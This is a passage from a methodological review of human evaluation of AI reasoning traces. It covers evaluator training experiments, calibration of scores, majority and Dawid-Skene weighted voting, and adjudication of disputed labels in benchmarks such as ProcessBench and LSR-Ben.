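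The researchers then tried three short training methods with 1,170 new workers, each of whom judged five texts. The first group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. The second group practised on three texts and saw the right answer and an explanation after each guess. The third group saw the same three texts, each beside a human or machine counterpart, and had to pick the machine's version before seeing the answer.

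| Training | Correct | Krippendorff's alpha in the three kinds of text | Texts called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.00 to 0.05 | 62% to 66% |
| Instructions | 52% | 0.05 to 0.11 | 58% to 68% |
| Practice with feedback | 55% | 0.05 to 0.06 | 54% to 58% |
| Comparison of pairs | 53% | 0.06 to 0.08 | 48% to 54% |

Only practice with feedback led to a significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Higher agreement did not mean higher accuracy. Alpha was highest, at 0.11, among workers who had read the instructions and judged stories, but they were right exactly half the time. Workers who compared pairs lost most of their bias towards answering "human" but were right only 53% of the time. As with rater-error training, correcting a visible bias did little to improve accuracy.

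Clark and colleagues estimated the benefit of practice with feedback at 0.25 standard deviations, which isn't comparable with the much larger effect in the personnel experiments. Each person judged only five texts, so luck alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and a gain of 5 or 6 points is about a quarter of that. If each person had judged 50 texts and all were equally skilled, the same gain would have been almost 0.8 standard deviations. A project should therefore report the gain in percentage points as well.

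The untrained workers had taken part in an earlier run of the experiment, so the researchers did not assign training at random. Differences between the two groups could explain part of the small gain. The result is also mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 is long out of date and identifying an author is a different task from checking an argument.

In a sample of workers' explanations, the share of comments about content rose from 25% without training to 50% after practice with feedback, while comments about form, such as spelling and style, became less common. Evaluators of reasoning traces need to make the same shift, because a fluent trace can be wrong. In this experiment, though, the shift improved accuracy only slightly.

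*How2Everything* (2026) used a task closer to judging reasoning. Annotators read step-by-step instructions written by language models and looked for failures that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. One model explained how to sell a share of a jointly owned property but left out a required 30-day wait. Annotators could see a correct procedure, but were not supposed to penalise harmless differences from it.

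In early pilots, many annotators penalised harmless differences, while others missed obvious failures because the text read well. Alpha was 0.273. The researchers improved the training materials and added examples of serious and harmless differences. They then gave annotators a short qualification test and chose the three who best understood the task. Alpha rose to 0.593 in the final round of 200 items.

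This large improvement can't be attributed to training alone. The final three annotators might have agreed well from the start, and the new examples also made the rules clearer. Agreement also depended on the question the annotators were answering, so a before-and-after comparison means little unless the question stays the same. Alpha was 0.593 for whether a procedure contained any serious failure, but only 0.307 for where the first one occurred.

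### Adjusting scores after training

Training often leaves differences in severity between evaluators, and a team can correct the scores instead of training people further. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, wanted to compare translation quality across 14 languages, which required separate evaluators for each language. The evaluators were professional translators with at least three years' experience, but even after training they applied the five-point scale differently.

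The researchers therefore also had everyone score the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, called a calibration set. Each pair had a machine translation and a human one. Several evaluators had agreed on each pair's score in earlier projects, which gave the set a consensus average. If that average is 3.0 and an evaluator's is 3.2, the evaluator is too lenient by 0.2, so the researchers would subtract 0.2 from all of that person's other scores. In the study itself, they grouped the evaluators by language and made one adjustment per group.

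Some of the adjustments were large. The average score for translations from Bulgarian into English rose from 3.70 to 4.19, while the average for Hindi fell from 4.94 to 4.64. Licht and colleagues had no true scores to compare these with, but the adjustments raised the scores' correlation with an automatic measure of translation quality from 0.80 to 0.85. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project covering many more languages, used the same method.

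A team that scores proofs could do this with a shared set of traces. The method is a simpler version of the Rasch correction described earlier. But subtracting a constant can't correct errors on particular traces. If the consensus average is 3.0, an evaluator who gives every trace a 3 will appear perfectly calibrated. Any mistake in the consensus also carries over into the corrected scores, because the method uses past agreement as the correct answer.

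### Separating training from selection and a new rubric

Agreement can rise between a pilot and the main round because the weaker evaluators were dropped, even if nobody learned anything. Suppose half the candidates judge 60% of traces correctly and the other half judge 80% correctly. They choose between two labels and make their mistakes independently. Two people chosen at random from a large pool will agree about 58% of the time. If the project keeps only the better half, agreement rises to 68%. A manager who trained everyone before dropping the weaker half might credit the training with the ten-point rise.

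A clearer rubric can also raise agreement. Licht and colleagues compared a scale for general translation quality with a more precise one that asked whether two sentences had the same meaning. Average Fleiss' kappa was 0.43 with the general scale and 0.55 with the precise one. When a team rewrites its rubric after a pilot, as the Open Proof Corpus team did, any later rise in agreement may come from the new wording, what the evaluators have learned, or both.

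To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to do the following:

- Finish any screening first, then randomly assign the remaining evaluators to training or a control group.
- Give both groups the same final rubric.
- Have the control group spend the same amount of time on the task. If the aim is to test feedback, they should practise on the same traces without receiving any.
- Test both groups on the same new traces, without discussion.
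- Keep everyone's results, including those of people who did badly after training.

The researchers should report agreement within each group, agreement with the gold labels, and accuracy. To measure accuracy separately, they need labels that don't depend on the trainer's interpretation of the rubric. They could insert known errors into computer-verified proofs and add some traces with naturally occurring errors, checked by experts who had no part in the training. Testing everyone again a few months later would show whether the effect lasts. To test a new rubric as well, they can give it to a randomly chosen half of each group and give the old one to the rest.

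A limited search for papers from 2025 onwards found no study that compares trained and untrained evaluators of model reasoning. Claims about how much training helps these evaluators therefore rest on evidence from other tasks, or on projects that changed several things at once.

The amount of work required may be one reason. Suppose each evaluator judges 50 traces and individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Detecting an average gain of 5 points with 80% probability would take about 63 people per group, or 126 in all. If each trace took 90 minutes to judge, as proofs did in Hard2Verify, the test alone would require 9,450 hours of work. At five minutes per trace, it would require 525. Detecting an average gain of 10 points would take only about 16 people per group.

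A large annotation company could run the experiment during ordinary work. It could train a randomly chosen half of its new evaluators in the first week and the other half in the second, and have everyone label the same traces in between. All the evaluators would still be trained, and the main extra cost would be the duplicate labels, which the company could also use to measure agreement.

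## Majority and weighted votes in three-evaluator panels

Even well-trained evaluators make mistakes, so many projects have three people label each trace and keep the label that at least two of them chose. How much this helps depends mainly on how often each evaluator is wrong and whether they are wrong about the same traces.

### How many errors a majority removes

Suppose each evaluator gives the wrong one of two labels with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority label is wrong if exactly two evaluators are wrong or if all three are. There are three ways to pick the two who are wrong, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three are wrong with probability p³. The majority's error rate is therefore

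3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 20%, this is 0.096 + 0.008, or 10.4%. If p is 5%, it is 0.7%.

| One evaluator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Voting removes a larger share of errors when the evaluators are more accurate. A majority vote of three removes about six of every seven errors if each person is wrong 5% of the time, but only about one in eight if each is wrong 40% of the time. If each person is wrong more than half the time, the majority does worse than one evaluator.

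Few trained evaluators are that bad overall, but many may be that bad at spotting subtle flaws. If each evaluator misses 60% of them, the majority misses 65%. Suppose instead that each misses 40% of subtle flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound traces, and 100 of 1,000 traces contain a subtle flaw. One evaluator would catch 60 flaws and raise 45 false alarms. The majority would catch 65 flaws and raise about 7 false alarms, so voting mostly removes false alarms. If the team flagged every trace that any of the three flagged, it would catch about 94 flaws but raise 128 false alarms. That rule is better for choosing traces to recheck than for setting final labels.

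The vote count shows which labels are doubtful. If each evaluator errs independently with probability p, the chance of a two-to-one vote with the majority wrong is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance of one with the majority right is 3p(1 − p)². The share of two-to-one labels that are wrong is the first expression divided by the sum of the two, which is p. These labels are therefore no more reliable than one evaluator's label, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. If p is 20%, 48% of traces split two to one and 20% of their labels are wrong, compared with only 1.5% of unanimous labels. A project that publishes its final labels should also publish the vote counts.

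### Calling a third evaluator only when two differ

If two evaluators agree, a third can't change the majority. A team can start with two and call a third only when they differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 20%, they differ 32% of the time, so each trace needs 2.32 judgements on average instead of 3, and the final labels are the same. For 1,000 proofs that take 90 minutes each to grade, as in Hard2Verify, the team saves 680 judgements, or 1,020 hours.

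The team loses some information by using a third evaluator only when the first two disagree. When the first two agree, their label is wrong 5.9% of the time in this example, and the team can't tell which of these traces a third person would have disputed. The team should mix disputed traces with ordinary ones so that the third evaluator doesn't know which are in dispute. It should calculate agreement from the original two labels only, because only disputed traces get a third.

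### When there are more than two labels

A panel of three always produces a majority when there are two labels, but with more labels, all three evaluators can choose different ones. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out that majority voting assumes the set of labels is small enough that some people will choose the same one.

When evaluators name the first wrong step, a solution with eight steps has nine possible labels, one for each step and one for "all correct". Suppose each evaluator picks the right label 60% of the time and spreads their errors evenly over the other eight. The panel then reaches the right majority on 65% of solutions, a wrong majority on 6%, and no majority on 29%. With only two labels and the same accuracy, it would reach a wrong majority on 35%. Having more labels therefore turns most wrong majorities into visible three-way splits. The real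 benefit is probably smaller, because evaluators' errors tend to cluster on a few plausible steps.

A team can settle part of such a split by voting first on whether the solution has an error, then on where it is. If the votes are "step 3", "step 5" and "all correct", two of the three evaluators think the solution is flawed, and only the location is unsettled. If the team simply takes the most popular label, "all correct" can win even when most of the panel found an error, as when two of five evaluators choose it and the other three each name a different step. For graded scores, the team can use the median.

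### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues faced this problem when they built ProcessBench, released in December 2024. The models involved are long out of date, but the annotation shows how often even experts disagree about where a solution goes wrong.

The problems came from four existing collections: GSM8K, which contains school mathematics, and MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which contain harder problems, up to olympiad level. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and a language model divided them into steps of similar size. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Every expert had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial.

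Three experts looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution. If they didn't all give the same label, the team added a fourth expert and, if necessary, a fifth, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. It also discarded solutions in which the experts found no error but the final answer was wrong, which made up under 1% of the total. In all, the team discarded about 30% of solutions.

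| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions on which the initial three experts agreed | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Correct solutions on which the initial three experts agreed | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Flawed solutions that needed five experts | 12.1% | 16.2% | 23.1% | 26.6% |
| Right final answers with a flawed step | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

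Experts agreed less on harder problems, and much less on flawed solutions than on correct ones. One reason is that everyone who accepts a solution gives it the same label, but two experts who both reject it may disagree about which step is wrong, as annotators often did in the physics pilot described earlier.

These percentages cover only the solutions that the team kept. Across all four collections, the initial three experts agreed on about 66% of the kept solutions. Since the team discarded about 30% of solutions, the experts agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions they read. If each discarded solution took five readings, almost two fifths of all the expert readings went into solutions that the benchmark doesn't contain.

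### What discarding does to a benchmark

Dropping disputed solutions makes a benchmark easier than the work it represents. It can even put automated graders in the wrong order. Suppose experts settle 700 of 1,000 solutions and discard the rest, and that two graders, X and Y, are right this often:

| | 700 settled solutions | 300 discarded solutions | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader X | 92% | 50% | 79% |
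| Grader Y | 90% | 65% | 83% |

Grader X beats grader Y by two points on the published benchmark, but Y would be the better choice in ordinary use, where both would do worse than they did on the benchmark.

Discarding also makes the labels look more consistent. Every solution in ProcessBench has three matching expert labels, but someone checking new solutions will regularly find some on which experts would disagree. Flawed solutions needed extra experts far more often, so the discarded solutions were probably flawed more often than the rest. If so, the share of right-answer solutions with a flawed step was even higher than the table shows. If 30% of right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems were discarded, the true share with a flawed step could be anywhere from 36% to 66%.

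There is a good argument for discarding some solutions, because a benchmark that uses labels experts can't settle may penalise a model for being right. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include particularly hard problems and that losing them could bias the set, but add that these solutions may have been too difficult for their annotators. That justifies leaving them out of the main score, but not discarding them entirely. A team could publish them separately with every expert's vote, so that others can see how a grader behaves on disputed cases and perhaps settle some of them later.

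### LSR-Ben, a successor

*LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same format to science and logic. The benchmark has 3,595 solutions by 15 models in nine fields, including physics, biology and deductive reasoning. Three annotators with at least a bachelor's degree marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, classified the error and gave a reason. They could skip a solution if they didn't know the subject well enough.

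When the three annotators did not all agree, each saw the others' labels and reasons and could accept or rebut them. If they still disagreed, they read the rebuttals and decided again. The team kept a label if at least two annotators supported it and discarded three-way splits. It also discarded solutions that the annotators had passed despite a wrong final answer.

Sun and colleagues excluded about 15% of solutions, half the rate in ProcessBench. This doesn't show that their annotators agreed more, because they required only two matching labels after an exchange of arguments. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues required three and describe no such exchange.

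Sun and colleagues report that all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the solutions in the benchmark, but their figures for the nine fields average about 81%, so there must be a mistake somewhere. They credit the exchange of arguments for the high agreement, which suggests that they measured it after that exchange rather than before adjudication.

The labels may also contain errors. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, flagged an earlier step than the annotators had in 41.7% of the flawed solutions. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that language models report errors where there are none. They may often be right, especially since they switched off the model's extended reasoning for this test. But annotators took only about ten minutes per solution in a pilot and earned a flat $2 for each, so they may have missed some early errors that the model flagged. An expert would have to recheck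 a sample of these cases to find out.

### "Majority agreement" as a statistic

Some studies report how often at least two of three evaluators chose the same label. With two labels, this figure is always 100%. With three, it is very high even by chance. If three people choose at random among three equally likely labels, all three choices differ in only 6 of the 27 possible outcomes, so at least two people agree 78% of the time. Chance agreement is higher when one label is more common than the others, reaching 86% if random evaluators use the labels 60%, 20% and 20% of the time.

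In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with legal training compared 500 pairs of reasoning traces about court cases without knowing which model had written them. For each pair, they chose "A wins", "B wins" or "tie". Majority agreement was 96.0%, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.615.

The two figures together roughly show how the votes split. If the annotators used the three labels equally often, an alpha of 0.615 means that two annotators agreed about 74% of the time. For 96.0% of the pairs to have a majority label as well, all three annotators must have agreed on about 63% of the pairs and split two to one on about 33%. About a third of the final labels would then rest on a split vote, which the 96.0% figure counts as agreement.

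A trace won a comparison if at least two annotators preferred it, and every other result counted as a tie. This is reasonable for three-way splits, because a tie lies between the other two labels. But a tie can then mean either that the traces were equally good or that the annotators disagreed about which was better.

Hu and colleagues also used the panel to check an automated judge, which matched the final human labels 84% of the time. A single annotator would do about as well. Under the same assumption about label frequencies, one annotator would match the panel's final label about 86% of the time, and that rate is raised by the annotator's own vote counting toward the label. The judge's 84% is not comparable with the 96% figure, which measures something different.

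### Why some votes should count for more

A simple majority vote gives each evaluator's label equal weight, even when some evaluators are more reliable than others. Suppose evaluator C is wrong 5% of the time, while A and B are each wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority label is wrong about 11% of the time, so C's labels alone would be more accurate.

If the project knew these error rates, it could weight the votes. With two equally common labels and independent errors, the best weight for each evaluator's vote is the logarithm of the odds that the evaluator is right. C's weight is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, and A and B each get log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85, so C outvotes the other two even when they agree. If A and B were wrong only 10% of the time, each would have a weight of 2.2, and together they would outvote C.

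Projects usually don't know the error rates, because they have no answer key. But if errors are independent, projects can work out the rates from how often each pair of evaluators agrees. In this example, A and B agree with each other 58% of the time, while C agrees with each of them 68% of the time. C must be the most accurate, because accurate evaluators agree with others more often.

The exact accuracy also follows from these figures. If two evaluators are right with probabilities a and b, whatever the true label, they agree with probability (1 + (2a − 1)(2b − 1))/2. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product (2a − 1)(2b − 1). It is 0.36 for C with A, 0.36 for C with B, and 0.16 for A with B. If c is C's accuracy, then

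(2c − 1)² = 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81

so c is 0.95, which is correct.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) turned this idea into a general method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were working on patient records, where nobody knew the true answer to a question about a patient. Their model needs only a list of who gave which label to which item, and evaluators don't all have to label the same items.

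For reasoning traces, the model estimates how likely each trace is to be flawed, what share of all traces are flawed, and how often each evaluator says "flawed" about flawed traces and about sound ones. A program can start from the vote shares, so that a trace with two of three votes for "flawed" counts as two thirds flawed. It then alternates between two steps:

1. **Estimate the evaluators.** The program treats the current probabilities as true and calculates each evaluator's rates. For example, A's rate of catching flaws is the sum of the probabilities of "flawed" over the traces that A flagged, divided by the same sum over all the traces that A labelled. The average probability over all traces gives the share that are flawed.
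2. **Estimate the traces.** For each trace, the program multiplies the share of flawed traces by the probability that each evaluator would give the label they gave if the trace were flawed. It does the same for "sound", and then scales the two results so that they add up to 1.

The program repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", though computers now run it quickly on datasets of ordinary size.

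Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a numerical example of how a reliable evaluator can outweigh two weak ones. In terms of reasoning traces, suppose that 20% of traces are flawed and that the program's current estimates are these:

| | Says "flawed" if the trace is flawed | Says "flawed" if the trace is sound | Label for this trace |
|---|---|---|---|
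| A | 75% | 40% | flawed |
| B | 65% | 30% | flawed |
| C | 90% | 20% | sound |

The two results for this trace are

flawed: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

sound: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the trace is flawed is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 0.11, although two of three evaluators called it flawed. The probability is low partly because flaws are rare in this example. But even if half of all traces were flawed, it would be only 0.34, so C's greater reliability is enough to reverse the vote. When the program next estimates the evaluators' reliability, it will count this trace as mostly sound, which slightly raises its estimate of how often A and B give false alarms.

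The model also gives no weight to evaluators who don't read the traces. If someone answers "flawed" 10% of the time regardless of the trace, their vote multiplies the scores for "sound" and "flawed" by the same number, so it has no effect. In a simple majority, it would count as much as anyone else's. A biased evaluator can still be useful. If a severe evaluator flags many sound traces but almost never misses a flaw, the model gives little weight to their "flawed" labels and a lot to their "sound" ones.

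### Where the model fails

The model estimates accuracy only from agreement. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* calls it "a popularity contest for labels". If evaluators share errors, the model can rate the wrong evaluator as the most accurate. In the earlier example where only C found the subtle flaws, A and B agree on every trace, and C agrees with them on 90%. The calculation above then gives A and B an accuracy of 100% and C an accuracy of 90%, when the reverse is true. Like a simple majority vote, the model would label all the subtle flaws "sound", but it would also rate C as the weakest evaluator.

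Small samples also make estimates of an evaluator's accuracy imprecise. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) shows that with enough evaluators and items, the model estimates accuracy about as precisely as if the true labels were known. Even then, the estimate for an evaluator who is right 80% of the time has a range of about 64% to 96% with 25 traces, and 76% to 84% with 400. Estimates from a panel of three will generally be less precise because the true labels remain uncertain.

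When flaws are rare, even a fairly large set of traces may be too small. If 5% of 200 traces are flawed, the model must estimate how often each evaluator catches flaws from only ten traces. An evaluator who catches 80% of flaws has a roughly one in ten chance of catching all ten. The model may then estimate that evaluator's rate as 100%, so their "sound" label overrules everyone else's, and further rounds won't correct this. Gao and Zhou prevent this by keeping the estimates away from 0% and 100%. Passonneau and Carpenter add a small fraction to each count, which has a similar effect.

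The basic model also assumes that each evaluator is equally accurate on every kind of item. Gao and Zhou describe a case in which half the evaluators are right 80% of the time on one kind of item and guess on the other, while the rest have the opposite strengths. If one kind is much rarer, the model gives most of the weight to specialists in the common kind, who can only guess on the rare one. A simple majority does better because the specialists in either kind have enough votes to decide the result. A project with mostly algebra proofs and a few geometry proofs could face this problem. It could fit the model separately for each subject, but then it would have fewer traces for each estimate.

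First-error labels don't fit the original model because it needs categories that mean the same thing for every item, and "step 3" in one solution is unrelated to "step 3" in another. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* notes that models with a single accuracy figure per person can handle such labels. But these models compare labels only for exact equality, so they treat neighbouring steps as a complete mismatch.

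### Related models and comparisons with a simple majority

One extension, GLAD, also accounts for the difficulty of each item. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, GLAD sets the probability of a correct label to 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the evaluator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An evaluator with an ability of 1 is right 88% of the time when β is 2, but only 62% of the time when β is 0.5. Modeling difficulty is more realistic for proofs, but it also requires a three-evaluator panel to estimate β for each trace from only three labels.

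*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a model for crowd workers who label carelessly to earn more. MACE assumes that on each item a person either gives the right label or picks one from habit, regardless of the item. It estimates how often each person does each, and the researchers report considerable improvements over standard methods. The model can't distinguish someone who passes traces without reading them from someone who reads carefully but overlooks hard flaws. This may not matter for setting labels, but it means the estimate can't give a manager proof that someone has cheated.

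*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018) tests six models and reports that model-based methods have proved better than majority voting for producing gold-standard labels. Theory supports this when a few good evaluators work among many poor ones. If 10 of 100 people are always right and the rest toss a coin, a majority vote is wrong about 15% of the time. Gao and Zhou prove that the error of the Dawid-Skene method falls exponentially as such crowds grow, even when there are too few experts for a majority vote to beat guessing.

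A panel of three gives the model much less information. If C is always right and A and B label by coin toss, all three pairs agree half the time, so the model can't identify the expert from the labels as it does in a large crowd.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid-Skene with a simple majority on simulated labels with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid-Skene did better by six to seven percentage points. Its advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 points when no annotators deliberately gave wrong answers, and grew to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. People looking for flaws in reasoning probably also tend to miss more than they falsely flag.

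These results favour the model, because each simulated vote depended only on the true label and the annotator's accuracy. With real proofs, annotators are often more likely to be wrong when an item is confusing, but the simulation did not include this effect.

A simpler rule that gave each annotator one weight produced the same labels as the majority when there were three votes. This can easily happen, because one annotator can outvote the other two only with a weight larger than their combined weight. Someone who is right 95% of the time can outvote two people who are each right 70% of the time under the logarithmic weights described above, but not if the weights are just the annotators' accuracies.

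Weighting is riskier for criteria such as clarity or persuasiveness, on which competent people can disagree. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for removing unreliable annotators from subjective tasks and found that the methods often removed annotators who disagreed rather than careless ones. When a method removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average label moved further from its true value. A weighted vote that gives dissenters little influence could have the same effect without anyone noticing.

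When three specialists judge a few hundred proofs, a simple majority with published vote counts is probably safer than the Dawid-Skene model, which is more useful when many people of varying quality have each labelled hundreds of traces. A project with a gold-standard set can also hold those labels fixed while fitting the model, which gives it some evidence of evaluators' accuracy besides their agreement with each other.

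## Adjudication and discussion of disputed cases

A majority can outvote the one evaluator who has found a real error. Many projects therefore have someone look at a disputed trace again and consider the reasons for each label.

### Four ways to settle a dispute

An expert can judge the trace without seeing the evaluators' labels. This keeps the verdict independent, but the expert may miss a flaw that an evaluator has already found. If experts find 80% of subtle flaws, they will wrongly clear one in five of the traces that an evaluator correctly flagged for such a flaw.

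An expert who sees both labels and the reasons for them can work faster by going straight to the alleged error, but a confident objection may lead the expert to reject a sound step. A team can reduce this risk by having the expert record an initial verdict before reading the reasons and making a final decision.

Some benchmarks leave only the disputed labels to an expert. For *ErrorRadar* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), about ten education specialists marked the first wrong step in pupils' incorrect answers to 2,500 mathematics problems. The specialists cross-checked the labels twice, and the head of the annotation team decided the cases that were still inconsistent. For *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on records of failed attempts by AI agents, two language models independently labelled what had gone wrong. A human expert resolved their disagreements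 about any failure that at least one model had rated as a main cause.

The two evaluators can also discuss the trace and try to agree. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher settled the ones they couldn't resolve. In a later stage, three workers labelled each item, and the researcher decided only when all three chose different labels, which happened in 152 of 3,600 cases (4.2%).

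In a joint review, all the evaluators and the project's leaders discuss the disputes and rewrite the rubric as they go. This takes the most time per trace, but it can prevent the same dispute from coming up again.

### What an adjudicator can correct

Suppose two evaluators each give the wrong one of two labels 20% of the time, their errors are independent, and an adjudicator who is wrong 5% of the time decides every dispute. For 1,000 traces, the expected results are:

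| Evaluators' labels | Traces | Wrong final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 40 |
| Different | 320 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 56 |

The final error rate is 5.6%, about half the 10.4% expected from a majority vote of three such evaluators. But 40 of the 56 wrong labels are on traces that never went to adjudication because the evaluators agreed, so even a perfect adjudicator would not correct them.

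If the evaluators tend to miss the same flaws, adjudication corrects fewer errors. Suppose each is still wrong on 20% of traces, but both are wrong on the same 10%. The number of disputes falls from 320 to 200, but the final error rate rises to 11%. The two language models in BenchTrace may well share some mistakes, and the human expert would not see those.

A project should therefore send the adjudicator some traces on which the evaluators agreed, mixed with the disputed ones so that the adjudicator can't tell them apart. But the adjudicator's label shouldn't automatically replace two matching ones. In the independent case, an adjudicator who reread all 680 agreed traces would correctly reject 38 of the 40 wrong labels and wrongly reject 32 of the 640 right ones. Only 54% of the rejections would be correct, and the number of wrong labels would fall from 40 to 34.

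If a second expert of the same accuracy has to confirm each rejection, about 36 of the 38 resulting changes are correct and only five or six wrong labels remain. This takes 70 extra readings. If the adjudicator names the exact error, the second expert can check that one step instead of the whole proof. Most teams can audit only a sample of the agreed traces, but even a sample shows what kinds of flaw both evaluators miss.

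*When raters disagree, then what* analyses an April 1997 scoring session of the Test of Spoken English, in which a third rater resolved discrepancies. It concludes that adjudicating only disputed scores can miss other anomalous ratings, and recommends also looking for scores that a Rasch model predicts badly.

Wind and Walker, in *A Model-Data-Fit-Informed Approach to Score Resolution in Performance Assessments*, used 5,000 simulated students to compare two ways of choosing which essays a third rater should rescore. Two raters scored each student's essay on four qualities, and for some students one rater's scores followed an implausible pattern, such as high marks on the hardest quality and low marks on the easiest. When the third rater rescored only essays with a gap of at least two points between the first two raters, 70% to 82% of the distorted cases still looked anomalous afterwards.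 When the third rater instead rescored essays with implausible patterns, the figure fell to 1% to 2%. The simulation favoured the second method because it contained the kind of error that method is designed to find. A project that scores proofs on several criteria could still use the method to choose which traces to audit among those on which raters agreed.

### Combining a third score with the first two

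With graded scores, a project also has to decide what to do with the original scores once a third person has scored the trace. Essay examiners have compared several methods, which Ahmadi (2019), in *A Study of Raters’ Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance*, defines. Suppose two evaluators give a proof 2 and 4:

| Method | Rule | Third score is 4 | Third score is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third score | average the original two | 3.0 | 3.0 |
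| Parity | average all three | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Tertium quid | average the third score with the closer original | 4.0 | 2.5 or 3.5 |
| Expert judgement | use only the third score | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Discussion | the original two settle on a score | no third score needed | no third score needed |

If the pass mark is 3.5 and the third score is 4, the proof passes under tertium quid and expert judgement but fails under parity. If the third score is 3, both original scores are equally close to it, so tertium quid needs a further rule, which determines whether the proof passes. Discussion could end at 2, 3 or 4, depending on which evaluator is more persuasive.

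Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four common methods of resolving differences between raters' scores and found that the choice of method could change the share of essays that passed. Some methods also gave higher reliability than others, but they warn that some may inflate it artificially.

When two scores differ, tertium quid adds a third and drops the one that fits worst. This can raise agreement even if the scores have nothing to do with the quality of the work. Suppose two people score proofs at random from 1 to 5 without reading them. Their scores match 20% of the time. When they don't, a third random score matches one of them 40% of the time, so the two scores that the method keeps match 52% of the time (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40).

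According to Ahmadi's review, studies by Johnson and colleagues in 2000 and 2001 found the highest reliability with parity. Their 2003 study found similar results for parity and tertium quid, though parity was slightly more reliable and tertium quid was less valid. In contrast, Elosua Oliden (2022) found that tertium quid was more reliable than parity or a simple average in a writing test for a professional setting, but its scores fitted less well with the assumption that the test measured a single ability. Since tertium quid can raise reliability artificially, the evidence slightly favours parity among these methods.

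Whether an expert's score should replace two evaluators' scores or be averaged with them depends on how much more accurate the expert is. Suppose all errors are independent and average zero, with a variance of 1 for each evaluator and v for the expert. The mean of the three scores has an error variance of (2 + v)/9, which is larger than v only if v is below 0.25. The expert's score alone is therefore better only if the expert's typical error is less than half an evaluator's.

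Averaging scores works for small differences in judgement, such as how much a gap in a proof matters. It fails when one evaluator has overlooked a fatal error. If a proof deserves a 1 and the scores are 1, 5 and 1, the average is 2.3, which is wrong even though two of the three scores are correct. When evaluators disagree about whether a step is valid, someone has to decide whether it is.

### An experiment with two scoring teams

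The best way to test a resolution method is to have two separate teams apply it to the same work and compare their final scores. *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays* (Hill, 2001) did this for a Pennsylvania school exam. More than 1,500 students each wrote four essays, and two teams of three people scored every essay on five qualities, so Hill could work out what would have happened under different rules for calling in the third scorer.

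| Result for a single essay | No adjudication | Adjudicating every disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Essays needing a third score | 0% | 79% |
| Correlation between the teams' totals | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average difference between the totals | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Totals within two points | 56% | 68% |
| Passed by one team and failed by the other | 14.0% | 13.3% |

Adjudication clearly increased only the share of totals within two points, and most of that gain was an artefact. Adjudicated totals were almost always even, and when Hill rounded the unadjudicated totals up to even numbers too, their share within two points rose from 56% to 64%.

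The even numbers imply that the final score on each quality usually came from two matching scores, with the one that differed dropped. That may explain much of the disappointing result. If two scores give a correlation of 0.85, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts about 0.89 for the average of all three. The third scorers were also ordinary members of the team, so they had no special expertise to correct the others.

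Narrower rules worked as well with less rereading. When the third scorer reread only essays that one person had passed and the other had failed, 18% of essays needed rereading and the two teams reached opposite verdicts on 13%. This suggests that a project that needs only a verdict of sound or flawed can adjudicate only the disputes that would change the verdict.

Basing the decision on three essays per student reduced disagreement more than any of these rules. The teams then disagreed on 8% to 9% of students, whichever rule Hill applied and even without adjudication. This supports the earlier advice to score more traces when the aim is to judge a model rather than individual traces.

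### Does discussion lead to better labels?

Take the two evaluators who are each wrong 20% of the time, and let s be the share of their disputes in which discussion ends with the right label. Their final error rate is

4% + 32% × (1 − s)

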